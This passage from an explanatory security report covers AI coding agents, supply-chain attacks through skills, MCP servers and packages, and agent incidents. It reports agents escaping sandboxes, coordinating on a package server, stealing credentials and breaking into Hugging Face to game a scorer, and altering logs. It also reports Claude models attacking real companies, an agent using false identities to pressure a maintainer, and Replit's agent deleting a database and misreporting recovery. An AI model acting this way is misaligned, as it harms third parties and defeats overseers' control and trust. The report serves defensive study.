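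The objection refutes any claim that identity is enough, but NIST presents identity as a foundation for tighter permissions. The usual reply is to tie those permissions to the task and check them at every action. DataRobot's *Identity as a lifecycle, not a setting* argues that such checks are needed because nobody can settle an agent's permissions in advance. VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article sponsored by Cisco, also calls for authorising individual actions. DataRobot and Cisco both sell products in this area, though the reasoning does not depend on that.

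Before each tool call, the harness would send a policy server the agent's name, the user, the task, and the proposed operation. If Priya's task concerned one repository and the agent tried to read another, the server would refuse, even though Priya is allowed to read both. This would stop many data thefts, and a simple rule could enforce it without review by a language model or a person.

It would not stop the back door, because the agent needs the right to write to its branch. Somebody still has to inspect the patch, but people tire of approving requests, and NIST warns that they start to click "allow" by reflex. It is therefore better for the company to save human review for the few steps that are hard to undo, such as starting the pipeline.

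If a back door gets through anyway, separate identities let the company see that session 4172 wrote the patch on Priya's behalf. It can then cancel that session's tokens and examine everything else the session changed. With a shared key, the company would have to suspect every change from that account over three years.

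## Tools, packages and connectors from third parties

An audit trail can lead the company back to session 4172, but that session may have run a great deal of code, and followed many instructions, that nobody at the company wrote. The agent supply chain is everything from outside that a company builds into its agent or connects to it. For the repair agent, this could include:

- the model, which the company rents or downloads
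- packages that the harness and the product depend on
- MCP servers, such as one that searches the bug tracker
- skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, for doing a particular kind of job
- data services that the agent calls, such as a public list of known software flaws.

Skills are the newest type of third-party add-on. The harness shows the model the name and a short description of each installed skill. When a task matches one, the model loads the full instructions and follows them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's coding agents all support the format. Unit 42 warns that a skill has the same authority as the agent, so a malicious skill can act through any service the agent has logged in to.

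### Components and documents

The operator installs or connects a poisoned component, whereas the agent only reads a poisoned document, such as a planted bug report, while working. The company can examine a component before installing it, but the repair agent has to read whatever reports arrive. A component can also affect every session, and any code in it can do harm without deceiving the model.

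Tool poisoning combines prompt injection with a poisoned component. Suppose the company connects an MCP server for searching bug reports, and the description of its search tool contains an instruction to read the configuration files first and include them in the query. The attack works like a prompt injection because the harness passes tool descriptions to the model. But the server is also a poisoned component, because the operator chose it and could have read the description beforehand.

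In practice, the risk depends on whether the company can lock the tool description before the agent sees it. If the server runs from a saved copy, the company can review the description once and keep it unchanged. A remote server can change its description after a review, so the company should treat the text with the same suspicion as a document.

Malicious skills are harder to defend against because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) points out that CaMeL and similar defences keep outside text away from the model that plans. But a skill only works if that model reads it, and a malicious command in a skill sits among many legitimate ones.

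### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers. Most of its users get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. In early February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 appeared to come from a single campaign. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) raised the count to 824 on 16 February, when the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills.

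A typical malicious skill offered something like YouTube summaries and listed a "prerequisite" to install first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs cannot scan. Mac users got a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500–1,000 a month to steal saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys used to log in to other machines.

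The malware-scanning service VirusTotal examined 314 skills from one publisher and judged every one malicious. Yet VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that no antivirus engine flagged the publisher's "Yahoo Finance" skill, because the file contained almost no code and the harm lay in its instructions. Among the few skills that worked differently, Koi found two prediction-market tools with a back door that opened whenever the user ran a search, and a weather tool that sent out the agent's settings file. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that change what the agent does in later sessions.

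These attacks hit personal computers, and people often installed the malware by hand. A cloud agent with a shell could follow the same installation instructions by itself. It would hold fewer personal passwords, but the malware could steal the credentials for the agent's role.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, cites the OpenClaw skills and discusses a criminal group called UNC6780 or TeamPCP. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that the group attacked open-source software from February to May 2026. The group's best-documented attack began with Trivy, a free program that many companies run in their pipelines to look for security flaws.

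1. Trivy's developers had replaced their credentials but failed to cancel at least one old one. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traces the whole campaign to a single credential of this kind.
2. On 19 March, the group used this access to point 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub component at malicious code, as NopalCyber's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports. A tag is a movable label, so a pipeline that asked for a familiar version received the new code.
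3. LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs can use many companies' models, ran Trivy in its own pipeline. Its developers believe the attackers obtained access to its publishing process this way.
4. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes.
5. The malicious versions searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

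Some victims may never have chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency. Customers who ran its official container image were safe because the image used fixed versions of its packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the group made money from stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

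### A worm in a hundred repositories

Mandiant also investigated a break-in at a software company where an attacker had hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned, and the developer's machine installed it, which let the package steal GitHub tokens. The attacker used the session to release Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program known as a worm, which reached about 100 internal repositories and took source code and secrets. The attacker then poisoned a package published under the company's own name, and a second employee installed it. Mandiant's case study does not explain how the attacker got the assistant to recommend the first package.

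| Case | What people trusted | Credentials exposed | What would probably have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw skills | A skill's set-up instructions | Saved passwords, login keys, the agent's API keys | Running only approved downloads |
| Trivy | A version tag | Secrets in the pipelines that ran it | Cancelling every old credential; requesting exact code instead of a tag |
| LiteLLM | The latest release of a familiar package | Cloud keys, database passwords, login keys | Fixed versions, or a one-day wait before installing new ones |
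| Shai-Hulud worm | An assistant's recommendation, then the company's own package name | GitHub tokens, repository secrets | Checking recommended packages against an approved list; keeping tokens out of reach of installed programs |

The repair agent can choose a package and install it without asking anyone. An attacker could plant a bug report that recommends a malicious package for handling apostrophes, which the agent might then install. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a reported case in which an AI coding agent helped write a change that added a malicious package, uploaded by North Korean attackers, to a cryptocurrency trading project.

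### How common are bad servers and skills?

Several measurements from 2026 can be compared with Koi's. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) and *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined MCP servers, while studies by Liu and colleagues and by Etteib and colleagues examined skills.

| Study | Population | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | All 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry, August 2026; code available for 14,353 | Search for 31 code patterns, corrected with 414 hand-checked results | About 7.6% have a serious weakness |
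| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 MCP servers from marketplaces and GitHub | Automated analysis; hand tests of reports on 100 servers | 124 of 150 tested reports confirmed |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills in two registries, January 2026 | Pattern search, then running the 4,287 suspicious skills | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 skills in three marketplaces | Language models, then human review of 359 flagged skills | 131 malicious (0.10%) |
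| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub, early February 2026 | Audit with every finding validated | 341 malicious (11.9%) |

Kraishan's estimate for MCP servers is the best because it covers a whole registry and comes with a measured error rate. Only 56% of the hand-checked findings were real, and correcting for this reduced the share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to 7.6%. Most of these servers accept connections without authentication, which reflects carelessness by their developers rather than malice. One person did the hand-checking, and a pattern in the code does not prove that an attacker could exploit it.

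Kraishan found no tool poisoning, which puts the rate of obvious cases in the official registry below 0.03%. However, a search for known phrases in source code can miss disguised instructions, and other marketplaces list servers that the registry does not. The set of live servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed on the internet in one July count, 193 were missing from the next count three days later. The rate of tool poisoning among servers that companies use remains unknown.

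Liu and colleagues have the strongest evidence on skills. They ran each suspicious skill in a container with fake credentials and recorded what it tried to do. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that had set off an alarm. But each run lasted at most 60 seconds, and the researchers never ran skills that matched no suspicious pattern, so their figure of 0.16% is a minimum. It also omits deleted skills. In an earlier crawl, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) left out 7,353 skills, or 17.3%, because their repositories had disappeared.

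Koi's rate is about 75 times the rate Liu and colleagues found, probably because one campaign had just flooded a small marketplace. Etteib and colleagues later confirmed only 48 malicious skills among 30,228 on ClawHub. Removals may explain part of the drop, but the team's detector also missed about half of the malicious skills in a laboratory test. All these studies count catalogue entries, not installations, so they do not measure how likely a typical user is to have installed something malicious.

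### Lists, pins and waiting periods

An approved list names the components an agent may use, and the harness or network blocks the rest. Such a list would stop most known malicious skills. Of 703 that *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected from ClawHub repositories, 607 relied on a fake prerequisite, which an agent limited to approved downloads could not install.

Such a list is weak because people approve components one at a time, while an agent combines them. Zha and colleagues describe a server with two tools. One runs commands, except for dangerous ones such as deleting files, and the other writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write the forbidden command into a file, then use the first to run that file. The researchers tested 20 reports of such combinations and confirmed 19. A company therefore has to consider what its approved tools can do together.

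Pinning means fixing the exact version of a component. A pin should use a hash, a fingerprint computed from the component's contents, because an attacker can point a version tag at different contents but can't change the contents without changing the hash. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place, so somebody has to update the pins.

MCP servers are difficult to pin. The official registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so users cannot check it for changes to them. Kraishan also found that 370 of the 8,900 servers with several versions had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but an agent cannot tell a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan suggests that client software record each server's host and package hash at first use and warn the user if either changes. This would still miss a remote server whose behaviour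 changes while its address and description stay the same.

A company can also wait before installing new releases. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days by default since July 2026, according to Vanderlee and Carrera. A one-day wait would have been enough to avoid the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million weekly downloads. A North Korean group poisoned axios in March, and the malicious versions were available for less than three hours. But waiting works only if somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime, and the company needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

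### Signatures, scanners and inventories

A digital signature proves who published a component and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the component is harmless. The publisher of the 314 malicious skills could have given each one a valid signature.

Signatures help when an attacker can upload a package but does not have the signing key. LiteLLM's attackers bypassed its official pipeline and uploaded straight to PyPI, so requiring a signature from that pipeline would probably have exposed the malicious packages. LiteLLM's developers have since begun signing their container images. A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. LiteLLM's public source code was clean, so the malicious packages could not have matched an accurate record. Neither measure would necessarily have protected the worm's second victim. A pipeline that signs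 whatever a company's staff submit will also sign code that an attacker submits through a hijacked account.

Scanners look for harmful code or instructions. Etteib and colleagues tested two existing scanners on 65 malicious skills, and they caught 13 and 10. Their own detector caught 62, but the comparison favours it because the test skills came from those their methods had already flagged. *Technical Report* (2026) found in its study of ClawHub that criminals also republish the same skill under new names.

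VirusTotal's (2026) scanning plug-in for agents lets the agent continue by default if the service is unreachable. Customers can turn on strict blocking, but it applies only to exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already flagged. Scanners are also part of the supply chain and can be compromised, as Trivy was. Mandiant reports that UNC6780 also used prompt injection against scanners built on language models.

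A private registry lets a company apply several of these controls in one place. The registry admits each package version only after a delay and a set of checks, and the agent's network blocks downloads from anywhere else. A registry that copies every new public release immediately adds little protection. A private registry also has no control over remote MCP servers, because the company calls them without keeping copies.

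An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every component in each system. A company can use it to check quickly whether it has a component that turns out to be malicious, although the inventory doesn't prevent attacks by itself. After the LiteLLM attack, companies without one had to search their old pipeline logs, and LiteLLM published scripts to help them. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend a separate inventory of the third-party tools in a company's pipelines, which would have included Trivy. For an agent, the list should also cover skills, MCP servers and the text of their tool descriptions.

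### Open or curated?

Open marketplaces let people give an agent new abilities without waiting for its developer to build them, an advantage VirusTotal acknowledges even while reporting the malware on ClawHub. Open publication also lets outsiders look for problems. Koi could audit every skill on ClawHub, and the registries removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported. Vanderlee and Carrera observe that people usually discover poisoned open-source packages much faster than attacks on a vendor's own source code or update system, though they add that the latter remain rare.

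Supporters of curation want someone to examine each component before it reaches a machine with valuable credentials. The quick discovery came too late for a company that installed LiteLLM during those 40 minutes. Users of open marketplaces cannot rely much on popularity either. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of security findings.

Curation takes a lot of work, though, and approvals go out of date. Koi argues that manual review cannot keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills. ClawHub now has VirusTotal scan every new skill automatically, and approves, labels or blocks the skill according to the result. This is a light form of curation with all the limits of scanning. Of the MCP servers that changed what they advertised, at least half first did so on the day they were published, so a review can be out of date within hours.

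The better choice depends on what the agent can reach. Someone trying out an agent on an empty machine has little to lose and may want hundreds of skills. The repair agent has access to private code and a pipeline token, and it probably needs only a couple of connectors and a stable set of packages, so a short curated list would cause the company little inconvenience. Most of those packages would still come from open registries, and the company would still depend on outsiders to find many of the bad releases during its waiting period.

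## Agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each found that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations or people, although no outsider had tampered with a bug report, a package or anything else the agents used.

### What counts as an uninstructed action

An uninstructed action is a significant action outside an agent's permitted scope that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The idea comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued in October 2026 with two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It calls the resulting event an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which US federal documents have used in place of "AI" since autumn 2026.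 The term does not imply superhuman ability.

An event counts as an incident only if the agent's actions compromise an explicit or implicit policy, a control or a security measure that the operator imposed to define the task's scope or to keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

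A footnote excludes prompt injection from control incidents because the attacker's text is itself an instruction. It is a control incident if the repair agent sends configuration files to an outside debugging service on its own initiative because a test keeps failing, but not if a planted bug report makes it send the same files to a stranger. The company loses the same files in both cases, but screening bug reports would help only against the planted report.

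Three other kinds of trouble are easy to confuse with uninstructed action:

- In a malfunction, the agent does its permitted job badly. The repair agent might fix the apostrophe bug with code that deletes the apostrophe from every customer's name.
- In an operator error, a person gives the wrong instruction or permission. A programmer might tell the agent to empty the test database but paste in the address of the live one.
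- A cybersecurity incident is defined by what happens to information or a computer system, whoever causes it. A thief who copies the private code with a stolen repository token causes one without involving the agent at all.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is information or a computer system. An agent that breaks into another company's systems causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise lists misuse, malfunction and unintended actions separately from attacks on AI systems.

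### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of them used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

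Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. It could get software packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed chronology.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, an agent that cannot reach the files for its task tries to get online through the package server and fails. Other agents start leaving notes for one another on the server. |
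| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices both the notes and some forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights on the server. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the test, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads the server. Responders discover the break-in and take the server offline. |
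| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online, reports the flaw to JFrog and resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and create a new message board on the server. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin. |
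| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and link their investigations. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

### The controls that failed

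OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package server. Agents could therefore write notes there without exploiting any flaw, and later agents could read them. The credential also gave agents a starting point for gaining administrator rights in June. Separate credentials with read-only access would have made it much harder for agents to create this message board.

The package server was a mirror that could fetch material from the internet, so it gave the sandboxes an indirect route out. When OpenAI discovered in early July that agents had taken over the server, it blocked the routes it knew about. Agents got back online within about two days, partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

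The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks' warning. Responders had already worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other systems, but the run continued. Even after the server failed, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the messages mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. It started shutting down the test 11 days after the renewed internet access on 8 July.

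### Why so many agents joined in

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

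The agents' instructions required them to use one particular flaw in each target program and warned that any other approach would fail. This was probably impossible for many tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task would search its surroundings for another way to pass, discover the package server and then find the messages. Agents that had more time were also more likely to join the discussion.

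OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get passing scores on impossible tasks. On either account, the agents wanted a better test result and had no other evident interest in Hugging Face. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

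Those requests from other agents complicate the federal definition. If an agent joins because another agent asked it to, it has received an instruction, but not from its operator or an outside attacker. The definition still seems to fit the incident as a whole, because no human or attacker started the chain. Whether it fit would be less clear if a single hijacked agent had recruited the other 699.

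The investigators had good access but only six days at OpenAI, and they could not query the research model. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of motives, because the investigators could check the counts against the server's records.

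Training had probably encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the interface did not allow. The agent took administrator control of the machine to change the time, and the training system rewarded it. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

### The damage

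OpenAI gives these measures of the damage at Hugging Face:

- Agents ran their own commands on 41 production workers, which process the site's datasets.
- They gained full control of at least one production machine and administrator-level access to a group of others.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They obtained credentials for cloud accounts, the company's private network and its staff messaging system.

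The agents went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also changed a private repository and triggered its automated pipeline, much as the repair agent can, but the change never reached the live product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and found the company's published software clean. At the time of the disclosure, the company was still checking whether customers' data had been affected.

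According to Fortune, the cloud company Modal Labs said that the agents had also gained access there. OpenAI later specified that the agents had taken over a Modal customer's application, and Modal said the break-in did not affect its own platform. The agents also kept stolen material in an account at an unnamed storage company.

Separately, on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator control of a group of machines there. This activity set off the alert that finally stopped the test. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

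### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI was testing the models' maximum ability, so it had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products. The agents also lacked the products' usual instructions and the second model that reviews risky tool calls. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments on ExploitGym with the harness and instructions from Codex, its coding agent. This setup could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. The reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

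These results suggest that an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to behave this way, but some risk remains, particularly for a company that runs many agents at once. Most of the 700 attackers joined after reading what other agents had discovered, so even if a hundred times fewer agents started looking for a way out, one might still discover something the others could use.

### Anthropic's three incidents

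OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude broke into the live systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, before OpenAI's incident, which was the first of its kind to become public.

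Claude's task in each case was to break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but set no limits on where to look. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
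|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran the package, and Claude used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. | Considered that the internet might be real, but decided it was in a simulation |
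| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5's reasoning shows how an agent can dismiss a correct suspicion. Early in the run, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then took the calendar date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged. The model also tried several ways of getting money to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. Anthropic says these efforts fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

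The most recent model behaved best, but it was the only one of the three to attack that target. The comparison is weak evidence that newer models are safer, because there was one incident per model and each involved a different scenario. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is also hard to apply elsewhere, because it depends on how many of those runs actually had an open connection.

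These incidents are harder than OpenAI's to fit into the federal definition. Anthropic had told Claude to attack a machine and never said that any reachable machine was off limits. The attacks were uninstructed only in the sense that they broke an implicit rule against attacking real companies. Opus 4.7 is the clearest case because it continued after recognising that the systems were real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had noticed the intrusion. A company therefore cannot count on hearing from the victim if its own agent does something similar.

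### The UK study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. In July 2026, it compared an existing simulated network with a new one by having agents attack both. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers.

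In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

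The 10 runs are not independent results, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity and later agents found and used accounts and public instructions that an earlier agent had left. The 21% for Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would start such an attack by itself. The tests also did not resemble ordinary use.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. This only partly explains the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had thought models with safety training would not need to be told. It had analysed whether the agents knew their targets were real, but had not yet reached a conclusion.

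One agent also planted instructions where it expected other companies' AI tools to read them. If a tool had obeyed, its owner would have suffered an ordinary prompt injection, and the tool's actions would have been instructed under the federal definition. So an agent can attack another company without being instructed to. The repair agent's defences against planted bug reports have to work whether a person or another company's agent wrote the reports.

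### Deletions and outages in production

Agents have also done damage in ordinary work, mostly by using permissions they already had. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from a description. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, despite instructions not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the service would separate development databases from live ones.

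This incident fits the federal definition well, although it predates the definition by more than a year. The freeze was an explicit policy, no attacker was involved, and the damage was significant. The false statement about recovery may have been a separate malfunction, since language models often produce false statements.

The role of Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, in an outage is less certain. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a system in December 2025, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. The newspaper's unnamed sources said this caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that customers use to track their cloud spending.

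Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

Amazon explained why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. If an engineer asked for the environment to be rebuilt, or knowingly approved the command, the deletion was an operator error. If the engineer asked for a small repair and Kiro deleted the environment without approval, the deletion was an uninstructed action that an operator error made possible. The public accounts do not establish which happened.

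### Bad configuration or capable agents?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. In its view, people left connections open, shared credentials too widely or described the task badly, and the agents did what these mistakes allowed, so the remedy is to run the environments properly.

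*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, takes a graver view, arguing that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anybody's ability to control them reliably and that future failures will have worse consequences. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, emphasises that the models compromised an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish without human direction. On this reading, capable agents now turn ordinary misconfigurations, which have always existed, into break-ins.

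| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the internet meant to be reachable? | No | No | Yes |
| How did agents get online? | By exploiting flaws in an internal server | Through a connection left open by mistake | Through a connection opened on purpose |
| What were they told about scope? | Use only the specified flaw | Everything is simulated; no limits on where to look | No specific ban on targeting real people |

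Bad configuration explains Anthropic's incidents well. Claude did not try to escape and used only basic techniques against its targets, so it would probably have stayed inside the exercise if the connection had been closed. Bad configuration also explains the database deletions, since an agent that already has permission to delete needs little skill to do so.

Configuration mistakes explain only part of the attack on Hugging Face. The shared credential was one such mistake, but the attack also involved a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. A less capable agent would probably have stayed in the sandbox despite the same mistakes. AISI's experience also suggests that capability matters. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

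Harm can increase even if people make mistakes at the same rate, because agents can become more likely to find and use the gaps those mistakes leave. The expected number of incidents is roughly the number of runs, multiplied by the share of environments with a gap, multiplied by the chance that an agent finds and uses the gap. Suppose a company makes 10,000 runs and one environment in 100 has a gap. If agents find and use the gap in one of every 1,000 runs where there is one, the expected number of incidents is 0.1. If they do so in one of every ten, it is 10.

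Both readings give too little weight to how much agents differ in their willingness to cross a boundary once they have found a gap. Anthropic's research model stopped when it recognised a real target, while Opus 4.7 continued. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack had undergone training that rewarded persistence. In OpenAI's later experiments, changing the harness and instructions made break-ins far rarer without making the models less capable.

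The evidence also comes from narrow conditions. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. AISI's study has since added a third, but all three involved cybersecurity tests in which safeguards were switched off and the agents had been told to attack something. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The production deletions show that agents can ignore limits in ordinary work, but not that they commonly break into other companies' systems.

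The engineering is much the same under both readings. A company should assume that an agent may look for any open route, and close those routes in software instead of relying on the agent not to use them. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about scope would probably have prevented its incidents, so such instructions are worth writing even though Replit's agent ignored a code freeze.

The repair agent will sometimes face an impossible task too, such as a bug it cannot reproduce or a fix that needs a database it is not allowed to open. If the harness keeps sending it back until the tests pass, the company recreates some of the conditions that led OpenAI's agents to the package server. The agent should be able to report that it cannot fix a bug and pass the bug to a programmer, and the company should treat that as an acceptable result. The harness should also limit the number of attempts,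 because OpenAI's agents became more likely to act outside their permitted limits the longer they worked.

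## Monitoring, approving and stopping agents

Even an agent with few permissions and clear instructions will sometimes do something its company did not want. Logging records what the agent does, and detection flags records that look wrong. Approval holds an action until a person or program allows it. Shutdown stops an agent that is already running.

Suppose a planted report has caused the repair agent to write a back door. Logging starts when the harness fetches the report and records every later step, but prevents none of them. Detection can raise an alarm as soon as the model issues a suspicious tool call, or hours later when a program reviews the whole session. Approval is most useful just before the agent starts the pipeline, because until then the back door exists only on a branch. Shutdown can happen at any time, but once the pipeline has installed the patch, stopping the agent does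 not remove the back door from the product.

### What a log has to hold

An ordinary access log may show only that an account made a request at a certain time. An agent's log also has to show what the model had read before it acted. For the moment when session 4172 starts the pipeline, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Input source | Bug report 8813, written by a member of the public; two private code files | Find every action that followed the same text |
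| Tool call | Start the pipeline on the branch "fix-apostrophe" | Compare the action with the agent's own summary |
| Credential | Pipeline token 27 (its name, never its value) | Cancel the token and look up its other uses |
| Result | Pipeline started at 03:12 | Tell a completed action from a refused one |
| Person responsible | Priya, who assigned the bug | Ask whether she wanted this |

If a stranger's report starts the session, the last field in the log should name whoever is in charge of the agent. The input source is the field most likely to be missing from ordinary logs. Without it, a company that discovers a planted report can't easily list the other sessions that read it.

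The agent must not be able to rewrite the log. Any program in the repair agent's container can use the role that writes the agent's log, so a malicious package could add false entries. The company should give the harness a separate credential, kept outside the container, that can add entries but not change or delete them. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used.

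### A million tool calls

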